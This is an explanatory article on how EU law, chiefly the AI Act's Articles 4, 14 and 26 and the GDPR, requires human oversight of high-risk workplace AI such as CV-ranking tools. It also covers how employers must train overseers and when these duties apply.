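# Training workplace AI users in human oversight, and human control as a safeguard in EU law

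## What is human oversight of AI at work?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system in use, judges its outputs, and corrects, rejects or stops them where needed. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires it for systems that pose a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some of those systems help employers decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss.

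A recruiter, for example, might use a CV-screening tool to sort 300 applications for a post. The tool compares each CV with the job description or with records of earlier hiring, then scores and ranks the applicants. The recruiter reads the files near the top and decides whom to invite. The recruiter may also move an applicant up, remove one or ignore the ranking. A decision like this to reject, change or reverse an AI output is called an override.

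The European Commission, the EU's executive body, discusses almost exactly this tool in its guidance for employers. Its *Employment* page classes the tool as high-risk, even though recruiters keep full discretion to override it, because the scores and rankings remain a primary input to the decision. A fault in the tool could therefore rank candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower, or exclude them. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise interprets the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final one. An employer therefore cannot take a ranking tool out of the high-risk category simply by having a recruiter make the final decision.

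How much the recruiter can catch depends on how many applications they read. At three minutes per CV, reading all 300 takes fifteen hours, and the employer presumably bought the tool to save most of that time. Reading only the top thirty takes an hour and a half. A recruiter who does this may well notice an unsuitable applicant among the thirty, but will not see a good one ranked 210th.

### Risk categories and roles in the AI Act

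The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* list four categories. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk, such as detecting employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Providers may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements such as those on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. Systems in the third category are subject to transparency duties. For example, people who talk to a chatbot must be told that it is not human. All other systems count as minimal or no risk, and the Act sets no requirements for them. When the Act was first proposed, an estimate put 85% of AI systems in this group.

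An AI system can be classified as high-risk by two routes. One covers AI in regulated products, including safety components. The other covers particular uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, both routes start from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

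The list of sensitive uses stands in an annex to the Act. In the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, a copy that a non-profit organisation keeps online, the employment entry covers systems for:

- recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements and the filtering of applications;
- decisions on the terms of work, promotion and dismissal;
- allocation of tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits;
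- monitoring and evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour.

EU legislators explained why in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that comes before the articles of an EU law. Their reason, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 57*, was that such systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and workers' rights.

An ordinary personnel department may use some AI tools that count as high-risk and others that do not. A tool used in employment may fall outside the list of high-risk uses, or it may be on the list but qualify for an exception, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exceptions do not apply to tools that profile people. The European Commission gives examples of tools that are high-risk and tools that are not.

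| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A system scores applicants' answers in an online assessment and ranks them for interview | A system proposes interview times from recruiters' calendars and applicants' availability |
| Task allocation | A law firm's system assigns client matters using a score that reflects, among other things, how quickly associates answer email | A booking tool matches employees' reservations with free desks |
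| Evaluation and dismissal | A tutoring platform's system suspends tutors whose performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and later closes their accounts | A system gives employees feedback on their quiz results in voluntary training |

Dismissal has a broad meaning here. The tutors in the Commission's example are self-employed and receive no notice of termination, but the Commission treats closing their accounts as dismissal because it ends their work.

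The Act then divides duties among organisations. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority in a professional setting. The company that sells the CV-screening tool is its provider, and the employer is its deployer. An employer that builds its own tool and puts it into service under its own name is both.

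The overseer is the individual an organisation assigns to carry out human oversight of an AI system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, calls this person the "human operator" in its briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In the AI Act, however, "operator" is a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain.

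Providers and deployers both contribute to oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* text, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the CV tool, the provider might build in a screen that shows the recruiter which parts of a CV lowered its score. The employer, as deployer, might require somebody to read the file before any rejection goes out.

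### Three ways to arrange oversight

Article 14 requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but does not prescribe one form of oversight. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group, name three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. At work, these correspond roughly to a person who approves each output, a person who monitors the system and intervenes, and a person who sets limits in advance and reviews the results in aggregate.

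Approving each output gives the overseer a chance to stop an error before it reaches anyone. It also takes the most human time per decision, because someone has to review every case. The time needed depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with deciding whether the driver is committing an offence. Judging a CV is closer to the second task. If the employer does not allow enough time for it, or the recruiter accepts rankings because a machine produced them (a tendency known as automation bias), the arrangement becomes nominal review, in which a person formally approves outputs without being able or expected to change them. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person nominally makes but a system in effect determines.

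Nominal review is hard to detect from approval figures alone. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers may have agreed so often because the system was usually right, or because they had stopped judging for themselves. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how often the system was wrong and whether those were the cases in which officers disagreed. Even a conscientious reviewer can miss a pattern that no single file reveals. For example, a recruiter who considers one applicant at a time may not notice that women score lower on average than men with the same qualifications.

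Monitoring takes less work per decision, since the overseer deals only with exceptions. In one of the European Commission's high-risk examples, a retail or logistics company's scheduling system ranks workers on signals such as punctuality and customer ratings, then allocates shifts automatically. A manager could monitor this system by watching the results on a dashboard and stepping in when something looks wrong. This depends on the manager's attention, and the EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare. The manager also cannot rely on the system for a warning, because automated systems often fail to recognise a situation that exceeds their abilities.

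The EDPS cites the extreme case of a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, which hit and killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The safety driver, who was supposed to supervise the car, was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators also criticised Uber's system design for doing too little to keep the driver's attention on the task. A manager overseeing a shift schedule has hours to react rather than seconds, but the extra time doesn't help with faults the manager can't see. The scheduler in the Commission's example lowers a worker's priority after the worker declines certain offers, and a dashboard that shows only whether every shift is filled would not reveal this.

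The third arrangement suits systems that make too many decisions for anyone to review one by one. The employer decides beforehand what the system may do alone (the CV tool may rank applicants, for example, but never reject them) and then examines statistics or a sample of past decisions. This can expose patterns that case-by-case approval misses. However, choosing samples and collecting and analysing data takes work, and errors can harm people before anyone finds them. As the EDPS points out, sampling happens after the decisions are made, and errors outside the sample may never be found.

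A random check can easily miss a tool's errors. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 10 of 2,000 applicants and the personnel department checks 100 of the decisions at random. Each wrongly rejected applicant has a 95% chance of staying outside the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.95 to the power of 10, or 60%. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups of people, and heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

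Employers can combine the arrangements, and there is a good case for doing so in hiring. A recruiter can approve each invitation, while an analyst compares scores by gender every few months. A colleague can also read a random selection of files from the bottom of the ranking, which is the only one of the three checks that gives the applicant in position 210 much of a chance.

### Users, overseers and affected people

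Using an AI tool at work does not make an employee its overseer. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to tidy up a job advertisement is an ordinary user. The AI Act requires the employer to support the AI literacy of that recruiter and of others who operate or use AI on the employer's behalf, but it does not require anyone to oversee the chatbot.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* text also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This duty will apply to the workplace uses listed above from December 2027. Under Article 14, the system must enable these people to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. An employee who may not depart from the CV tool's ranking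 could use the tool but could not be its overseer.

The affected person is the one about whom the system produces an output, here the job applicant. Applicants have no control over the tool, but Article 26 of the Act requires employers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. The EDPS would also give affected people feedback forms and clear routes of appeal, arguing that they see failures that developers and auditors often cannot.

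The same person can have more than one of these roles. A recruiter may both use and oversee the CV tool, and becomes an affected person if the employer introduces another system that scores recruiters on speed. A larger employer might separate the roles, so that twenty recruiters use the ranking and one manager has the authority to suspend it. The manager then depends on the recruiters to report what they notice.

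AI literacy means the general skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition in Article 3 covers providers, deployers and affected persons. Since July 2026, the law has given employers some latitude. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to take measures that support AI literacy but not to guarantee any individual's level.

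Competence to oversee a system is narrower and more demanding than AI literacy, because it concerns one tool in one job. An AI-literate recruiter knows that AI systems can discriminate and that a high-confidence score can be wrong. To oversee the CV tool, the recruiter also has to know, for instance, whether it marks applicants down for gaps in employment, how it treats a foreign qualification it cannot match, and how to reopen a rejected application. Some of that knowledge must come from the provider, but the recruiter also has to understand recruitment itself, since a person who cannot tell a good application from a poor one has no basis for disagreeing with the ranking.

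## Why does EU law treat human control as a safeguard for health, safety and fundamental rights?

Under Article 14(2) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when people use a high-risk system as intended and when they misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. This applies particularly to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for these systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to recital 66, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, legislators considered all these requirements, including oversight, necessary to mitigate the risks effectively and saw no reasonably available alternative that would restrict trade less.

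A person in the workplace can catch foreseeable misuse more easily than a developer can. For example, a manager who must cut three jobs might run the current team's CVs through the recruitment tool and pick the three lowest scores. The provider tested the tool on applicants for vacancies, so its accuracy figures are of little use for judging redundancies, and a CV may contain nothing about how well somebody has worked since joining. An overseer who knows what the tool is for can refuse to use the scores that way.

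According to *Recital 73*, which accompanies Article 14 and is reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, people should be able to oversee how a system functions, ensure that others use it as intended, and address its impacts over its lifecycle. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, and it should respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The "if" matters because intervening can also do harm. For example, a nurse who switches off a patient-monitoring tool after two false alarms will no longer be alerted to real problems.

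Legislators required more oversight where a mistake would do more harm. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as facial images, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. The second check helps less if the same blurred photograph misleads both people. EU or national law may waive the double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

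### Design comes before oversight

A provider has to reduce risks before anybody oversees anything. The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires providers to manage risks throughout a high-risk system's life, and its fifth paragraph sets out the measures they must take:

1. eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
2. where appropriate, mitigate and control the risks that they cannot eliminate;
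3. give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

The risk that remains after this is the residual risk, which the provider must judge acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. Design has to come first because the second item on the list covers only risks that the provider cannot eliminate, although Article 9 does not expressly require providers to follow the list in order. EU machinery law has long used a very similar list and does prescribe the order.

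The list does not mention human oversight by name, but its place there can be inferred from Article 14(2), which directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. A stop button or a review screen is a way of controlling such a risk, and the overseer needs the provider's information, and perhaps training, to use it well. The words "in particular" leave room for an overseer to catch a fault that the provider should have designed out, but they do not remove the provider's duty to do so.

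A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose a CV tool ranks 40 of every 1,000 suitable applicants too low to get an interview, and a reviewer finds half of them, which leaves 20. If the provider first corrects the tool so that it misplaces only 10, a reviewer who still finds half leaves 5. Without the correction, the reviewer would have to find 35 of the 40, or almost nine in ten, to reach the same result. The reviewer may find fewer than half after the correction, because the ten remaining errors could well be the hardest to spot.

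Article 9 also requires the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. A company that sells its tool to firms with one personnel officer should not count on that officer to run statistical tests. But the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If an employer gives one recruiter 300 files and one afternoon, the provider can do little about it. The Act therefore gives deployers duties of their own. One reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 91* page, is that somebody has to monitor how the system performs in a real-life setting.

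### How a person prevents harm

Article 14(4) lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, but these abilities prevent harm only if overseers use them at the right moment. The overseers' work is easier to understand as five steps, each of which depends on something different.

| Step | What must be true | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The overseer sees information that would look different if the output were right | The rejected applicant's file never reaches the recruiter |
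| Understand | The overseer knows the task and the tool well enough to tell a fault from a surprising but correct output | The recruiter takes a low score for an unfamiliar foreign degree as a fair verdict |
| Decide | The overseer has the authority to depart from the output and can use it without penalty | Managers question every override and never an approval |
| Act in time | The means of intervention works, and the overseer can still avert the harm | The system sent the rejection emails overnight |
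| Report | Somebody records the problem and tells people who can correct the cause | The recruiter moves one applicant up, and the tool repeats the mistake next week |

An overseer has to complete the first four steps to protect the person affected. Even if each step succeeds nine times out of ten once the previous one has succeeded, the overseer prevents the harm in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). An employer that wants to improve this rate should look for the weakest step. For example, a longer course on automation bias won't help an overseer who already notices errors but has no authority to correct them.

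Reporting faults protects people the system affects later. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from data gathered after a system goes on sale, so a fault that an overseer reports in one office can lead to a correction for every customer. If overseers correct outputs without telling anyone, the provider has less reason to think anything is wrong.

The argument for oversight depends most on the noticing step, and in particular on the reviewer having information that the system lacks. A reviewer who sees only the tool's data, and knows no more about the task, has little basis for correcting it. A colleague who has met the applicant, or a nurse who can see the patient, has information that the tool doesn't. The next three examples, one for each interest that Article 14(2) protects, differ mainly in where that information comes from and how much time the reviewer has to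 use it.

### Health: a clinical tool that misses a finding

A hospital uses a tool that checks chest X-rays from the emergency department for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. It misses one, so that X-ray stays among the routine ones. The radiologist would recognise the collapse at once, but may not open the image for four hours.

The doctor at the bedside has better information because she can see the patient growing more breathless while the image sits in the routine queue. To act on it, she also has to know that the absence of an alert does not mean the X-ray is normal, be free to demand an immediate reading, and have a radiologist to call. The miss may have been an isolated failure, but if the hospital keeps a log and finds that most misses involve images from the portable machine it uses for patients who cannot stand, the provider has a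 specific fault to investigate.

The AI Act generally treats AI in medical devices as high-risk, according to *AI in Medicine* (2026) from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), its report on the political agreement, the trade association MedTech Europe expressed disappointment that medical technologies remain under the Act's high-risk requirements. Those requirements will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They might still change, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make medical device law the primary framework. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the overlap between the Act and medical device law to be settled mainly through this proposal.

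### Safety: a machine that should be stopped

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe an imaginary forklift with an AI system designed to detect imminent collisions and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. The driver can easily see and understand the danger and can brake without permission, but has very little time. At 10 km/h, a forklift travels 2.8 metres before the brakes begin to work if the driver takes one second to react. A driver who has learned to expect the system to brake may take longer.

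Reporting fails altogether in this story. The truck keeps no record that would let the driver or a safety representative tell whether the sensors, the training data or something else in the AI system caused the failure. The driver has saved one colleague, but the employer doesn't know whether the other trucks have the same fault.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from one part of the AI Act's list of product laws to another. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, this excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. An explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists human oversight among these requirements and gives 2 August 2028 as the date they must apply from.

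Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, fear that the transfer will weaken the protections. The timing is less worrying than their word "limbo" suggests, because AI in other regulated products becomes subject to the high-risk rules on the same date. If the Commission keeps to its deadline, forklift drivers will wait no longer than users of AI medical devices. Their concern about content is better founded, because nobody yet knows exactly what form each requirement will take in the new machinery rules.

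### Fundamental rights: a ranking that disadvantages women

No single file shows that a CV tool disadvantages women, so the evidence has to come from totals. Suppose 200 women and 200 men with similar qualifications apply, and the tool's top forty contains ten women and thirty men, which is 5% of the women and 15% of the men. If sex made no difference to the ranking, ten or fewer women would make the top forty only about once in a thousand shortlists.

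The analyst can't tell the cause from the figures alone and has to find out whether, for instance, the tool marks down career breaks or the two groups differ in some way that matters for the job. This can be hard. The European Commission's *AI Act* page mentions hiring as a case where people often cannot learn why a system reached its output, which makes unfair treatment difficult to assess. Moving one woman up the list leaves the fault in place for the rest, so somebody needs the authority to set the whole ranking aside, and has perhaps a few days to do so before the invitations go out. The employer should then tell the provider, since other employers may be using the same tool.

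### Reasons that do not depend on catching errors

EU law would give job applicants a claim to human attention even if a hiring system made fewer mistakes than any recruiter. Catching errors would then be a weak reason to keep a recruiter involved, but the applicants' claim would remain. It predates the AI Act and comes from Article 22 of the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Safeaipro's compliance guide *AI human oversight* quotes the article's central rule that people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's recitals gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

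The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents to it, or if the law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The person does not have to show that the system made an error. The courts must decide how much a human has to contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

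In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the Commission's expert group connected the same right to a wider set of reasons, including dignity. The group wrote that AI systems should treat people as moral subjects, and not merely as objects to sort and score. On this view, a rejected applicant has a complaint if no human considered the application, even if a recruiter would have rejected it too. Dignity is a fundamental right, so Article 14(2) also covers it, and the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the article lists it first among those rights.

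Another reason is contestability, people's ability to challenge decisions made by AI systems and by the humans who operate them, which the group treated as part of fairness. An applicant might have a two-year gap on their CV because a parent was ill. A tool that lowers the score for gaps can't take this explanation into account unless someone designed it to. A recruiter can listen, decide whether the explanation matters and change the result. The recruiter can also give the reasons the applicant needs to challenge the decision, but a recruiter who simply adopted the tool's score has none to give.

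The guidelines add that people can seek redress only if they can identify who is accountable for a decision. Naming an overseer helps with this, but that person need not take all the blame. Ståhl and Romani insist that responsibility for new risks at work belongs to those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, not to workers. The AI Act is broadly consistent with this, because it places its oversight duties on providers and deployers. If an employer disciplines a recruiter for following a ranking that the recruiter had no time to check, nobody is held accountable for the actual cause, which is the employer's failure to allow that time.

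These reasons are strongest where a system judges people. They add little in the forklift example, where there is no decision to contest and the colleague mainly wants the truck to stop. They also require a reviewer who can change the result. Without one, the applicant has nobody to persuade, so nominal review fails on these grounds as well, however accurate the system is.

The expert group's guidelines say that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance should be. Testing can catch some of the errors that people would otherwise have caught, but it is harder to see how it could make up for someone losing the chance to be heard.

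### Why a human reviewer does not make a system low-risk

If a person genuinely takes a decision, it is not solely automated and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Human involvement has no such effect under the AI Act, where a CV-ranking tool remains high-risk even when a person takes the final decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which adding a human reviewer does not change. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so if a provider could avoid that classification by promising a reviewer, it would also escape the duty to make the review effective.

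What people do around a system can matter in one limited way. A provider may exempt a system on the list of sensitive uses if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
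- it performs a task that is merely preparatory to an assessment.

The human role may help to show that a condition holds, but the draft interprets all four conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for an assessment. A system also doesn't "improve" a person's work if it substitutes a substantially different answer. The Commission would assess a tool's modules together if they jointly influence a decision about somebody, so splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules wouldn't help it meet a condition.

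The draft also defines "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider the system's result together with the elements that went into the original assessment, so a quick glance at an on-screen warning is not enough.

Systems that profile people cannot be exempted from high-risk status, which could surprise employers who want software to check their own recruiters. In one of the draft's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The first task alone might qualify for the exemption, but the evaluation counts as profiling, so the system stays high-risk. An employer that buys AI to monitor the people who oversee its hiring AI may therefore have a second system that needs human oversight.

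The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and businesses had until 23 July to comment, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to the Legal 500 article. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the draft. Employers would still be unwise to plan on a reversal of the position on human involvement, because that position follows closely from the Act's focus on intended purpose.

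Technical standards are also late. Providers that follow the Act's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers designing oversight measures for December 2027 therefore do not yet have a harmonised standard on oversight to follow.

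## What must employers do about training under EU law?

The AI Act contains two duties relevant to training. Article 4 covers everyone who uses AI on the organisation's behalf, including a recruiter who asks a chatbot to edit a job advertisement. Article 26(2) requires more but covers only the people who oversee high-risk systems. As of December 2026, employers must comply with Article 4, but Article 26(2) does not yet apply. The table compares the two duties using the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amending regulation's additions and deletions.

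| | Article 4: AI literacy | Article 26(2): human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any AI system | High-risk systems |
| People | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The people the deployer assigns to oversee the system |
| What the employer must do | Take measures that support the development of their AI literacy | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the necessary support |
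| Level required | No specific level for any individual | Whatever overseeing that system requires |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025, in its present wording since 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Highest fine set in the Act | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

An employer can comply with Article 4 even if some employees learn little from the measures it takes. Article 26(2) is stricter because the person assigned to oversight must have the competence and training the task needs. The sentence that frees employers from guaranteeing anyone's level of literacy applies only to Article 4. For example, if a recruiter attends a well-designed course and still cannot interpret the CV tool's scores, the employer may well have complied with Article 4. But once Article 26(2) applies, the employer could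 not properly assign that recruiter to oversee the tool.

Article 26(2) does not prescribe a course, a number of hours or a certificate, so an employer could train its own recruiter, pay the provider to do it, or appoint somebody who already has the skills. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures specified by the provider. An employer may therefore appoint one full-time overseer or three part-time ones, but all three would need the necessary competence and authority.

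Article 4 also applies to overseers, because they are staff. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) says that having a "human in the loop" does not exempt an organisation from Article 4, and that literacy matters more for such people because they cannot oversee a system they do not understand.

### How the 2026 amendment changed Article 4

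The original Article 4 required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the Act now states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Employers must still take into account what their people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it.

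The old wording also required only an employer's best efforts. The more important change is that the words "sufficient level" are gone. An authority could once have asked whether a company's recruiters knew enough to use the CV tool, but now it has to ask what the company did to help them learn, and whether those measures suited the recruiters and their work. That second test still has some force, because a company that sends all its employees the same twenty-minute video about chatbots and does nothing else has arguably ignored the context of its recruiters, who use a scoring tool that affects other people's careers.

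Employers should check the date of any guidance they use. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a 2025 Q&A, still describes a duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has updated its advice. According to its *AI literacy*, employers do not need standardised training, an external certificate or an AI officer to comply. The regulator applies the duty to organisations of every size, and to employees as well as contractors and service providers who use AI on an organisation's behalf.

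The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The Commission and the member states must also support organisations' efforts, particularly those of smaller firms.

Legislators gave their reasons in recital 8 of the amending regulation. Organisations had reported that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it raised compliance costs, especially for smaller enterprises. The recital adds that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it.

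The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further and replaced the mandatory duty on organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. AI Campus, a German online learning platform, therefore welcomed the final version in *EU AI Act* (2026) as a pragmatic adjustment that kept AI literacy compulsory.

Critics saw the change as a retreat. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by nine organisations including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, lists AI literacy among the safeguards that the amendment "weakens or complicates". The organisations also object to the process, saying the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and produced no robust impact assessment, when it could have supported the existing law with guidance and money.

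The legislators' point about small firms is reasonable. A bakery with eight employees and one chatbot subscription would have struggled to show that its staff had reached a "sufficient" level when nobody had defined one. Their remark about strategic priorities is weaker, because a legal duty adds little burden for companies that already prioritise literacy and exists mainly for those that don't. A narrower amendment could have relaxed the test only for small firms. Losing the test matters less for high-risk systems, provided that Article 26(2) takes effect as planned.

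### When the oversight duty begins

Article 26(2) was due to apply to the listed uses, including hiring and managing workers, from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, the delay resulted from late standards and guidance, and from member states that were slow to set up the authorities that supervise the Act.

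These dates do not apply to every employer, because Article 111(2) exempts older systems. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's rules for that system apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. According to recital 39, the exemption applies to a system's type and model rather than to individual copies. If a provider first sells a CV tool in March 2027 and never significantly changes its design, an employer that buys the tool in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26(2) to appoint a trained overseer for it.

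How often this will happen depends on how much providers change their products. A provider that rebuilds its ranking model or adds the scoring of video interviews may well lose the exemption, while one that only fixes bugs probably keeps it. An employer cannot tell from using the software whether the exemption still applies, so it should ask the provider when the model first went on sale and what has changed since. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems do not change.

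EDRi and its co-signatories argue that the delay rewards providers for selling systems before the deadline. The incentive is real, but a provider keeps the benefit only by leaving the design largely unchanged, which puts it at a disadvantage when competitors improve their tools every few months. Oddly, the exemption also means that two people could apply for similar jobs on the same day in 2028 and only one might have a legal assurance that a trained person oversees the ranking, because the other employer uses an older tool.

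Article 26 will not apply to machinery, because the amendment moved machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime. The replacement requirements in the machinery rules will apply to manufacturers. The company that runs the forklift with automatic braking will therefore have no duty under Article 26(2) to assign a trained overseer, but safety law requires it to train the driver.

### What binds an employer in December 2026

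Directive 89/391/EEC, adopted in 1989, is the EU's general law on safety at work. A directive requires governments to pass national laws that achieve its aims, and employers then follow those laws. Article 12 requires employers to give each worker adequate safety and health training, specific to the job, when they recruit or transfer the worker and when they introduce new equipment or any new technology. They must adapt the training to new risks and repeat it periodically if necessary. They cannot charge workers for the training and must provide it during working hours. Employers must also assess risks to their workers, and consult workers or their representatives when planning to introduce new technology.

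The directive's training duty covers risks from AI systems, even though the directive does not mention AI. If a warehouse introduces a system that tells pickers which shelf to visit next and how fast to get there, it may bring risks of strain, collisions and stress. The employer therefore has to train the pickers to deal with those risks, including what to do if the pace becomes unsafe. This duty applies now, whether or not the system counts as high-risk and regardless of when its provider first sold it.

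Safety law leaves a gap when AI harms people other than the employer's own workers. A faulty CV ranking hurts applicants but does not physically harm the recruiter who uses it, so Directive 89/391/EEC gives the employer little reason to train recruiters to spot discrimination. Until Article 26(2) of the AI Act takes effect, the legal basis for that training is mainly Article 4 of the Act, together with equality law and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

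National law and collective agreements can add to these requirements. Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, and to encourage collective agreements that do so. A company agreement could, for example, entitle recruiters to two days of practice before a new screening tool goes live. Article 26(3) preserves deployers' other obligations under EU and national law.

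The table applies these rules to five systems that a large logistics or healthcare employer might use.

| System | Main source of training duties in December 2026 | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for drafting job advertisements | Article 4 | No oversight duty under Article 26(2) |
| CV-ranking tool | Article 4 | Article 26(2) from 2 December 2027, unless the tool is exempt as an older system |
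| Tool that checks X-rays | Article 4, and safety law for risks to staff | Article 26(2) from 2 August 2028, with the same exemption |
| Forklift with AI braking | Safety law | New design rules for manufacturers from 2 August 2028 |
| Platform that suspends couriers' accounts automatically | Article 4, and the Platform Work Directive where national law has implemented it | Article 26(2) from 2 December 2027, with the same exemption, and the directive in the remaining countries |

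### Stronger protection for overseers in platform work

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. One of its aims is to promote human oversight in algorithmic management, which means the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive also covers cleaning, care work and translation done through a platform, and the EU has an estimated 43 million platform workers.

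Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee individual decisions that automated systems take or support, and to evaluate the effects of those decisions. Platforms must carry out this evaluation at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. The people responsible must have the competence, training and authority for the task, including the authority to override automated decisions. The article also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

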